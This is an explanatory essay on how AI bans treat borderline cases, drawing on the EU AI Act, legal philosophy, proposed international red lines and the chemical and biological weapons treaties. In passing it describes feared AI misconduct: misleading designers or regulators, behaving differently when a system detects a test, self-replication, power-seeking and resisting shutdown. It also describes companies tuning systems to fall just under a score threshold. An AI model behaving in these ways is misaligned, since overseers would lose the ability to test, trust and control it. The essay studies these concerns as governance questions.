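# How AI Rules Treat Cases at the Edge of a Ban

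## What a prohibition line is and why its edge is disputed

Many laws and international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) ban a small number of practices outright. A prohibition line, which campaigners often call a red line, is the boundary between what such a rule bans and what it does not. The European Union's AI Act has banned a list of practices since February 2025, including inferring people's emotions at work or in schools. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its employees are angry, but it may use voice recognition to track whether its customers are angry, for instance to help staff cope with a difficult caller. Both examples come from the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, in which the EU's executive body explains how it interprets the bans.

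The same software can track the emotions of both customers and employees. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a bank's software that picks up a customer's shaky voice, labels her frustrated and prompts the agent to calm things down. The article then raises the possibility that a company will use the same technology to score the agent's tone. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, customer tracking stays outside the ban only if the system does not track employees at the same time. Since every call includes both voices, a company that wants to stay outside the ban has to keep the agent's voice out of the analysis.

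The Act still regulates customer tracking. An emotion recognition system that falls outside the ban is classed as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU postponed these duties in 2026, so they start for such systems on 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act treats the two call centres more differently than its drafters planned.

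A third call centre is harder to place. It analyses its agents' voices only to help them train, and it shows the results to nobody who decides on pay or promotion. The European Commission's guidelines would allow this. Lawyers object in *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act or in its recitals, the introductory text that explains its aims. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the bans mean, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025). A company that runs the training tool is therefore relying on a reading that a court could reject.

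The core of a ban consists of the cases that everyone applying it agrees it covers, such as tracking employees' anger. The periphery, or grey zone, consists of the cases near the line where informed people disagree whether the ban applies, or where it narrowly fails to apply. The training tool is in the grey zone because lawyers disagree about it. The customer tool is there because it is lawful on the Commission's reading but so close to the banned practice that people can reasonably ask why the line runs where it does.

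### Core and penumbra

The best-known account of rules as having a clear centre and a blurred edge comes from a 1958 exchange between two legal philosophers. H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can argue about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people can communicate through general words only if each word has some standard instance that nobody doubts, and he called these instances the core of settled meaning. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. Hart thought that some idea of what the law ought to be makes one decision better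 than another.

The EU's ban on inferring emotions has this structure. Anger is a standard example of an emotion. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as fatigue, so the ban does not cover software that warns a tired pilot. Smiles are harder to classify. In the European Commission's view, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, because that is not emotion recognition, but inferring from a smile that a person is happy is.

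Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked Hart's claim that some cases are clear from a rule's words. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without some idea of its purpose. The word "vehicle" only seems to decide the case of an ordinary car by itself, because a noisy car has to stay out whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians, and nobody needs to ask which.

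Fuller's second example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning falls asleep sitting upright. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a police officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the passenger would really have been unfaithful to the law.

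Half a century later, Frederick Schauer (2008) argued in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart and Fuller disagreed mainly about the core, not the penumbra. Their deeper disagreement was about how formal law should be, that is, how far officials should follow a rule's words when they conflict with its purpose. Legal systems can answer that question differently.

The two call centres illustrate Fuller's view better than they first appear to. The Act bans inferring the emotions "of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The European Commission reads "workplace" to include shops, so the literal wording could cover a shopper. She falls outside the ban because its purpose is to protect people from those who hold power over them at work or in school. For the same reason, the Commission includes job applicants, who have no workplace yet but already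 depend on the employer's goodwill.

### Rules and standards

A lawmaker who expects disputes at the edge of a ban can try to settle them in advance or leave them for later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes this choice economically. A law is a rule if its content is set before people act, and a standard if its content is set afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the police officer measures the speed and has no say over which speed is unlawful. An instruction to "ensure safe driving" is a standard, because the officer must work out what safety requires each time.

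AI bans come in both forms. The EU's ban on building face databases is close to a rule, since it names the method (untargeted scraping), the sources (the internet or CCTV footage) and the product (a facial recognition database). *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes a United Nations resolution that calls on states to stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The word "undue" is too vague to determine whether a given system must be stopped. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is looser still, urging governments to consider whether they need bans at all.

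Kaplow separated the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be one line long, and a long statute can still leave a judge to define its decisive word. Under a rule, legislators have to decide cases in advance, which is hard when the products change every few months. Under a standard, companies have to guess how a regulator will judge them, and a company that guesses wrong finds out after it has released the product. The Commission's guidelines fall between the two, because their worked examples help companies predict that judgment but do not have the force of law.

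### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Settling the line in advance has its own drawback, which Schauer (1991) explained in *Rules and the Rule of Law* through the minimum driving age. The minimum age is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but age is only a rough sign of responsibility, so any cutoff will bar some people who would drive well and admit some who will not. Nearly every rule is both over-inclusive, covering cases that its reason does not, and under-inclusive, missing cases that its reason does cover.

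Suppose that 2,000 teenagers in a town want to drive, half of them aged fifteen and half sixteen, and that 300 of the fifteen-year-olds and 800 of the sixteen-year-olds would drive responsibly. A perfect rule would bar the other 900 and nobody else. These are the results of three possible cutoffs:

| Minimum age | Responsible teenagers barred (over-inclusion) | Irresponsible teenagers admitted (under-inclusion) | Total mistakes |
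|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 16 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 17 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |

A minimum age of sixteen produces the fewest mistakes, but it is the best choice only if the two kinds of mistake matter about equally. Raising the age to seventeen keeps another 200 irresponsible drivers off the road but also bars another 800 responsible ones. This is worthwhile if admitting one irresponsible driver does more than four times as much harm as barring one responsible driver. The more harm irresponsible drivers do, the higher the age should be. People who want a safety margin use the same reasoning to leave a gap between the threshold and the point where they expect serious harm.

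A responsible fifteen-year-old might ask for an exemption from the ban on driving at her age. An official who agrees is treating the age limit as a rule of thumb. An official who refuses, while accepting that she would drive well, is treating the limit as a reason in its own right. Schauer holds that a rule exists only to the extent that officials do this, though he did not claim that they always should.

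Schauer also noticed that officials can more easily narrow a rule that covers too much than widen one that covers too little. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" sign, few people would mind an exception for a well-behaved guide dog, but a judge or police officer who used the sign to turn away bears and pigs would seem to claim much more power. Schauer warned that this impression depends on a view about which official errors are worse. The EU guidelines make both kinds of correction, since the training exemption narrows the ban and the inclusion of job applicants widens it. Here the lawyers objected to the narrowing, perhaps because an exemption that the legislature did not write gives a company little protection in court.

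These disputes are partly about who decides. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. A precise ban keeps the decision with the legislature, while a vague one leaves it to regulators and courts, and to company lawyers until those bodies act.

### What a ban attaches to

Lawmakers who agree on what worries them can still write quite different bans, because a ban can attach to a use, a capability, a purpose or an effect. The worry about emotion tracking at work fits all four:

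- A use-based prohibition forbids doing something with an AI system. No employer may track employees' emotions with AI.
- A capability-based prohibition forbids building or releasing a system that is able to do something, whatever anyone uses it for. No company may sell software that can infer emotions from a voice.
- A purpose-based prohibition depends on what the maker or user intends. No company may sell software intended for tracking employees' emotions.
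- An effect-based prohibition depends on what results. No employer may run a system that leads it to treat staff worse because of the emotions that the software attributes to them.

The customer tool is lawful under the use-based version and unlawful under the capability-based one, because software that can detect anger in a caller can also detect it in an agent. Under the purpose-based version, it is lawful as long as the seller intends it for customers, even if some buyers use it on their staff. Under the effect-based version, nobody knows whether it is lawful until staff have felt its effects.

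Real provisions can depend on a mix of acts, intentions, capabilities and results. The ban on inferring emotions covers both the sale and the use of a system, and its exception depends on intention. The European Commission adds in a footnote that when a system is sold, the ability to infer emotions can be enough for the ban to apply. The Commission applies the ban on untargeted scraping for face databases by looking at the result. A company that scrapes images of one group after another, naming a "target" each time, breaks the ban if it ends up with what untargeted scraping would have produced.

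Rules based on a system's purpose raise the problem of how to establish that purpose. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system's purpose is the one its provider gives in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider a good deal of influence over how its system is classified. States also disagree about what a ban should apply to in the case of autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes combines intended purpose with foreseeable output.

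### Tools for the edge

Drafters have four common tools for marking where a ban stops, including definitions and thresholds. A definition fixes the meaning of a word. The European Commission limits emotion recognition to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. Software that infers an employee's mood from how she types therefore falls under the ban, while software that analyses only the content of a text does not. A threshold is a number or a stated level of ability at which a rule starts to apply, such as the age of sixteen or, in AI rules, an amount of computing power.

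A licence is permission that an authority gives in advance for an activity that is otherwise forbidden. The minimum driving age is a threshold that sorts people by a number, whereas the test for a driving licence examines each person individually. The test catches many of the irresponsible sixteen-year-olds in the table, but it requires examiners and fees and creates waiting lists.

An exception is a case that the rule itself excludes from the ban, such as medical or safety uses under the emotion ban. A waiver, by contrast, is an official's decision that a ban will not apply in a given case. Exceptions have disputed edges too. An employer might call stress monitoring a health measure, but the Commission reads the exception narrowly and says that general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify.

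An international ban made by treaty binds the states that join it. It usually reaches a person or company only after a state has passed and enforced its own law, and gaps can arise at either step. EU regulations are an exception, and the AI Act's prohibitions bind providers and users directly, as Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* points out.

### Three positions

Writers on AI rules disagree about how to treat cases at the edge of a ban. Some would draw a sharp line well short of the point where they expect serious harm, accepting that it would ban some harmless systems. Others would ban only the core cases and require a licence for those near them, so that an authority examines them before anyone acts. Still others would leave the edge to existing law and the judgement of national regulators and courts, arguing that these bodies can weigh facts that drafters could not have foreseen.

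## The case for a sharp line with a safety margin

Campaigners for sharp prohibition lines are mostly thinking of harms that nobody could reverse, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. By contrast, if a regulator misjudges a case of emotion tracking at work, a court can overrule it and the company can switch the software off. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of control. A ban on such behaviour has to stop people before they break it, so everyone has to know in advance where the line is.

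Rival states have another reason to want a sharp line. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Officials on either side can tell whether a proposed launch system would break that rule. If the presidents had instead promised to keep automation at "an appropriate level", each side would have picked its own level and suspected the other of picking a higher one.

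A sharp line is also hard to bargain away. A general who wants AI to launch missiles in just one kind of emergency has to ask for the first exception to the rule, and everyone can see that granting it would weaken the rule. Under the vaguer promise, he would ask for slightly more automation each year, and no single request would clearly be the one to refuse.

Rivals can also check each other's compliance more easily if they agree on what they are looking for. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Campaigners also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which enemies negotiated during the Cold War, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The nuclear pledge has no inspectors either, and software inside a foreign command centre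 is harder to check than stocks of nerve agent.

### The campaign for international red lines

In March 2024 senior AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
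- take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

The ban on deception protects the other bans, because tests are worthless on a system that can fool the testers. The scientists wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted countries to register the largest models and to lose access to global markets if their rules failed an international audit.

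The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* turned this kind of proposal into a public campaign. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, but no government has. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Among them are the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. Some signatories, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that a treaty would bind.

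The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves that choice to scientists and diplomats, but it offers examples, such as a ban on systems that people cannot immediately shut down. Its organisers also describe a more modest goal for the same date, which is a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states to start negotiations.

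The organisers report that they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it looks, because the organisers chose whom to invite. The match is not exact either. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on the London workshop of December 2025, groups the views of 76 experts from 16 countries under seven headings. It adds AI control of critical infrastructure and a category for human rights and justice, and merges children's safety with manipulation. More importantly, people who agree on an area of risk can still disagree about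 where to draw the line. The London participants all worried about manipulation but struggled to define "material" manipulation.

### What happened in Geneva

The organisers had hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with a seat for all 193 member states, would end with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities in his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He used the term more broadly than the campaign does, to mean that human rights are not negotiable and that in justice, healthcare and policing, machines may inform decisions but humans must make them. He called separately for a ban on "killer robots".

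Civil society groups pressed for more. Just before the meeting, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) urged the two co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome, arguing that such bans merely apply existing human rights law to AI. After the meeting, five coalitions used the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to ask that the co-chairs' summary call for prohibitions or moratoria on systems ranging from biometric mass surveillance to AI that meaningfully increases the threat from biological weapons.

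*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs found emerging convergence, and red lines are not among them. The four are AI's promise for development, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation.

In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review by three lawyers of the statements made in Geneva, reached a similar conclusion, finding that access to AI was the recurring theme. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law, but the statement of the Group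 of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027, so it cannot produce an agreement by the campaign's deadline.

A smaller group of countries could go ahead alone, as happened with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which the largest military powers refused to join. Such a group could keep products that endanger children out of its own markets. It could do much less about runaway AI development, because the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds about 15%. The experts in London broadly agreed that working through existing coalitions, procurement rules and sector laws was more practical than waiting for a treaty.

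### What makes a good red line

*AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council, proposes three criteria for a good line. It should be clear enough that people can define and measure the banned behaviour. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, because it causes severe harm and offends widely shared norms. The line should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

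Russell and his colleagues checked their own examples against these criteria and conceded that some fall short. Bans on defamation and discrimination are not universal because countries define these terms differently. More surprisingly, the ban on "advising on weapons of mass destruction" also falls short. Few things are more obviously unacceptable, but they admit that the ban is difficult to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

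Suppose three people ask a chatbot how to keep a bacterial culture alive. The answer helps a student with her coursework, tells a professional nothing new, and gives a would-be attacker the step he was missing. A ban on particular answers would treat all three alike, because the answer is the same. The IDAIS scientists instead asked whether a system substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can study that by comparing people who work alone with people who use the system, a method the London participants suggested for studying manipulation. But somebody still has to decide how much improvement is too much, and whether to measure it in novices or experts.

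### The safety margin and its price

A ban on causing a pandemic would add little, since causing one is already a crime everywhere. The important question is how far short of a pandemic to draw the line. Advocates want a safety margin partly because tests can miss what a system can do, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. The London participants discussed "stop-gaps", thresholds that would trigger stricter rules before a loss of control could happen.

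The other reason for a margin is that AI improves while regulators respond. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of its first report, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. Suppose regulators expect serious harm from systems that can complete 80-hour tasks unaided, and need a year to notice that a company has crossed a line, agree on a response and enforce it. If task size doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the line has to sit at 10 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold, and the line has to sit at about 24 hours.

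| Time regulators need | Line if ability doubles every 7 months | Line if ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 44 hours | 28 hours |
| 12 months | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 months | 7 hours | 1¼ hours |

The 80-hour figure is invented, and task length is at best a rough sign of danger. But the table shows how quickly the margin grows when institutions are slow.

A safety margin bans every system between the line and the danger point, even though none of them would do serious harm. With a line at 10 hours, these include systems that could have written useful software or helped with medical research. Margins that protect people rather than buy time have similar drawbacks. Some London participants wanted strict bans on children's access to powerful AI, while others warned that broad bans could violate children's freedom of expression and deprive them of good tutoring.

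A margin also weakens the line politically. The nuclear pledge is easy to defend because everybody can see what is wrong with a machine that starts a nuclear war. A system that can do 11 hours of work is not obviously unacceptable, and its makers can truthfully say it has hurt nobody. The further the line is set from the danger, the less it meets the second of Russell's criteria, and the harder it will be for governments to resist requests to move it.

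Advocates could avoid this by leaving the line at the catastrophe and building the margin into the burden of proof. The operator of a nuclear power station has to show in advance that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. The supporters writing on the OECD's site want AI developers to meet the same requirement, and to redesign their systems if they cannot. They concede that developers "probably" cannot meet it for many current systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Strictly applied, the rule would therefore take much of today's AI off the market, a far bigger margin than most in the table. The supporters accept this because they think the necessary level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what developers can achieve. Governments that came to Geneva asking for more access to AI are unlikely to agree.

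### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed researchers about AI that does AI research and so helps to build its own successors, one of the hardest cases for a red line. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (here OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. Because the sample is small and was partly recruited this way, the reasons people gave are more informative than the number who held each view.

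Twenty participants counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they split over whether red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is looser than a ban.

The clearest divide by affiliation was over the danger itself. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more sceptical. Doubts about red lines also came from outside academia. All the participants whom Field and colleagues quote by number on the difficulties of red lines work or used to work at a frontier company, or work at a non-profit.

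These participants named three difficulties. First, defining a line more precisely moves it further from the risk that motivated it. Second, lines are hard to verify and enforce, which a company researcher called "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance, and many expected companies to keep their most capable research systems in-house, where outsiders could not see a line being crossed. Third, lines are hard to time. A former company researcher said that lines set too early could hold back beneficial work and lines set too late would be useless. Several participants said the systems of that summer could do tasks of one to two hours, so the strictest line in the table would already have been too late.

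Another former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Advocates could accept that description, since a simple rule leaves little room for argument.

### Why concrete lines drift

A forecaster at a non-profit described the specification problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. The IDAIS ban on AI that improves itself without human approval is an example. The scientists feared that AI would speed up AI research until people could no longer follow or control it, but their wording covers much more than that. An AI tool that makes ordinary code run faster also speeds up the training of the next model, and the London participants noted that companies already use AI to train and improve AI. The wording might also fail to cover a dangerous case if a person approves each step with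 a click.

A drafter could replace the phrase with a test score and ban any system that scores above 80% on a set of AI engineering tasks. An inspector can check that. But a system that scores 85% may be harmless in a laboratory where people choose and review every experiment, while a company that runs thousands of copies of a system scoring 75% may get the acceleration that the scientists feared.

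The London participants discussed a different concrete rule, a ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers set during training) while they are running. This is more precise than "improve itself", but a company could comply and still have its AI design and train a more capable successor overnight, and that successor could then repeat the process.

Like a minimum driving age, both rules cover some harmless cases or miss some dangerous ones. But unlike an age, a score is something a company can control, by training a system to score 79%, so the mismatch between rule and risk can grow once the rule is in force.

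Advocates reply that some lines drift much less than others. The nuclear pledge bans the feared act itself. A system also either copies itself to another computer or doesn't, and the supporters on the OECD's site think a ban on autonomous self-replication can be clearly defined in technical terms. They are less confident about "power-seeking". Drift is worst when a ban targets an early sign of harm instead of the harm itself. A safety margin requires that kind of ban, so advocates who want both a sharp line and a wide margin have to rely on the lines that drift most.

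For the harder cases, the same supporters recommend marking one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that is definitely not. Experts would then work through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. For power-seeking, the supporters suggest a definition along the lines of an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition would cover an assistant that rents a larger server to finish a user's job, so they add that a list of special cases could clarify it.

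The method is sensible, but the list would need constant additions as companies release new products, and someone would need the authority to add to it. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* propose an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, together with national regulators that would license and audit advanced systems. Under that plan, licensing officials would handle many of the cases near the line.

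## The case for banning a core and licensing what lies around it

Chemical companies have worked under a system like this since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons but leaves ordinary chemistry legal, and it puts the substances closest to weapons under limits, reporting duties and inspections. People who want a small banned core for AI, with graded duties around it, cite the treaty as their model.

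Its drafters had to deal with substances that have very different uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A ban on phosgene would also have stopped factories from making plastics with it, and a list of forbidden poisons would have missed any poison invented after the signing.

### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by what it is for. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, publishes the text. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.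 WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students who simulate OPCW meetings, lists two others: law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity.

Suppose a defence ministry says that it keeps a nerve agent to test gas masks. Protection is a permitted purpose, but the amount must also be consistent with that purpose. A few grams would be, but a stock of fifty tonnes is too large for testing masks and is a chemical weapon even if nobody has put any of it into a shell.

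Checking quantities makes it harder to lie about purpose. A chemical inspector can compare a ministry's account with what is in its warehouse, whereas the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI rely on what a provider writes about its own product.

The criterion still leaves some cases in dispute. Members promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", according to the treaty text published by Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre, but their police may use tear gas on a crowd. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and the gas killed more than 100 of the hostages. States disagreed for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 a majority of the members who voted decided that police may not release them as an aerosol.

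### The three schedules

The criterion determines what is illegal, but inspectors also need to know which of the world's many chemical plants to visit. The treaty has three lists for this, called schedules. They rank chemicals roughly by their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government guidance (2016). A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because a company could convert such plants to make weapons.

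| Category | Typical chemical | Inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A past weapon with little or no other use, such as sarin | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous, with some commercial use | Plants above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous, but made in bulk for industry, such as phosgene | Plants above 200 tonnes a year |
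| Other organic chemicals | Most of the rest of the industry | Plants above 200 tonnes a year |

The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 and for other plants come from NACWC's *Thresholds*, a notice from the Indian authority that applies the treaty. Companies that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts report their past and planned activities every year, as NACWC explains elsewhere. Inspectors then check the reports for accuracy. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, though no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

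Schedule 1 comes closest to a licensing system. Governments must approve facilities that make more than tiny amounts of these chemicals. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* sets out the other limits. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may export them only to another member, which may not pass them on to a third country.

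The schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical, but not whether it is a weapon. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, which is used to disinfect drinking water, is not on any of the schedules, yet anyone who releases it to kill people is using a chemical weapon.

This separation matters because lists go out of date. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on any schedule. Members added the Novichoks the following year, a change that OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes as the first amendment to the lists since the treaty came into force. A ban on only the listed chemicals would have left out the Novichoks for 22 years. Supporters of sharp AI red lines who want to clarify "power-seeking" with a list of special cases would face the same risk unless they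 also included a general definition.

Graded duties also make mistakes at the edge less serious. Inspectors may visit a plant that makes 210 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and will not visit one that makes 190 tonnes, but neither plant has to close. If a single line separates banned AI products from legal ones, a company that lands just on the wrong side loses its whole product, so it has a strong reason to argue about where the line is.

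The treaty also gave countries without large chemical industries a reason to join, because Article XI encourages free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and the open exchange of scientific knowledge. The governments that asked in Geneva for access to AI would probably prefer an AI treaty that bans little and protects trade in the rest to one with a wide safety margin.

### The biological convention

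The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test. It bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. But it has no schedules or inspectors.

Quantity is also a less reliable guide here, because microbes reproduce and a small sample can soon become a large stock. Vaccine laboratories have much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories, and sometimes the same organisms.

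Members tried for years to add a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group. Its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report was by then agreed or close to it, with five working days left, in December.

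Even a full agreement in December would not establish inspections, because the draft's section on verification only lists topics that later talks might cover. The group would set up two permanent bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

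### Whether the treaties reach an AI model

Neither treaty mentions software. The chemical convention's definition covers toxic chemicals, the munitions that release them, and equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with those munitions. An AI model that proposes new molecules is none of these. The biological convention likewise covers organisms, toxins, and the weapons and equipment that deliver them.

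Some uses of a model would break the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to develop chemical weapons or to help anyone "in any way" to do so. A government whose scientists used a model to design a nerve agent for its army would be developing a weapon, even if they had not yet made any. If it knowingly built such a model for another country's chemical weapons programme, it would be helping that country develop them. Members must also forbid people on their territory to do what the treaty forbids to states, so a company that did either of these things would break national law.

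A company that releases a general chemistry model is in a different position, even if a terrorist later misuses the model. Whether the company had helped the terrorist would probably depend on what it knew or intended. The biological convention is even narrower on this point, because its ban on helping others to acquire weapons mentions states, groups of states and international organisations but not individuals.

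Anyone who used a model to make a new agent for a hostile purpose would have made a weapon, whether or not the agent was on a schedule. Inspectors would be less prepared for it, because their routine visits are based on the schedules and the size of the plant.

Both treaties therefore ban by purpose, and a model with dangerous abilities can be lawful under them until someone uses it for a weapon. Licensing dangerous models would fill that gap, but the chemical treaty is only a partial guide to how to do it. Its inspectors learn a lot from the quantity of a chemical. Models have no equivalent measure, since a single copy can answer students, professionals and attackers, and copying it costs almost nothing. In this respect AI is more like a microbe, and governments have failed for half a century to agree on how to inspect work with microbes.

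### Tiers for AI systems and weapons

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a short list of practices, including emotion tracking at work and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and most other software has no special duties. General-purpose models have separate obligations, which are heavier for the most powerful ones. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for breaching the high-risk duties. But most high-risk products need no licence, since their providers may check their own compliance before selling them.

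The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, meaning a ban on some and rules for the rest. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to ban two types:

- weapons whose effects are unpredictable
- weapons that target people directly

Countries could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit their targets, the area and time in which they operate, the situations in which soldiers use them, and the scale of the attack. The experts negotiating at the UN use the same two tiers in their draft text.

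The ICRC is concerned about control, because someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will hit, or when and where. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack would be lawful. Targeting people is especially difficult because soldiers who surrender or are wounded stop being lawful targets, and the weapon would have to detect that change. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

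A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles operates for seconds, over open sea, against objects that are always military. The ICRC does not want to ban such weapons. A drone that circles a town for six hours looking for vehicles to attack would break most of the proposed limits, and a drone that picks out individual fighters would be illegal under the proposal however short its flight.

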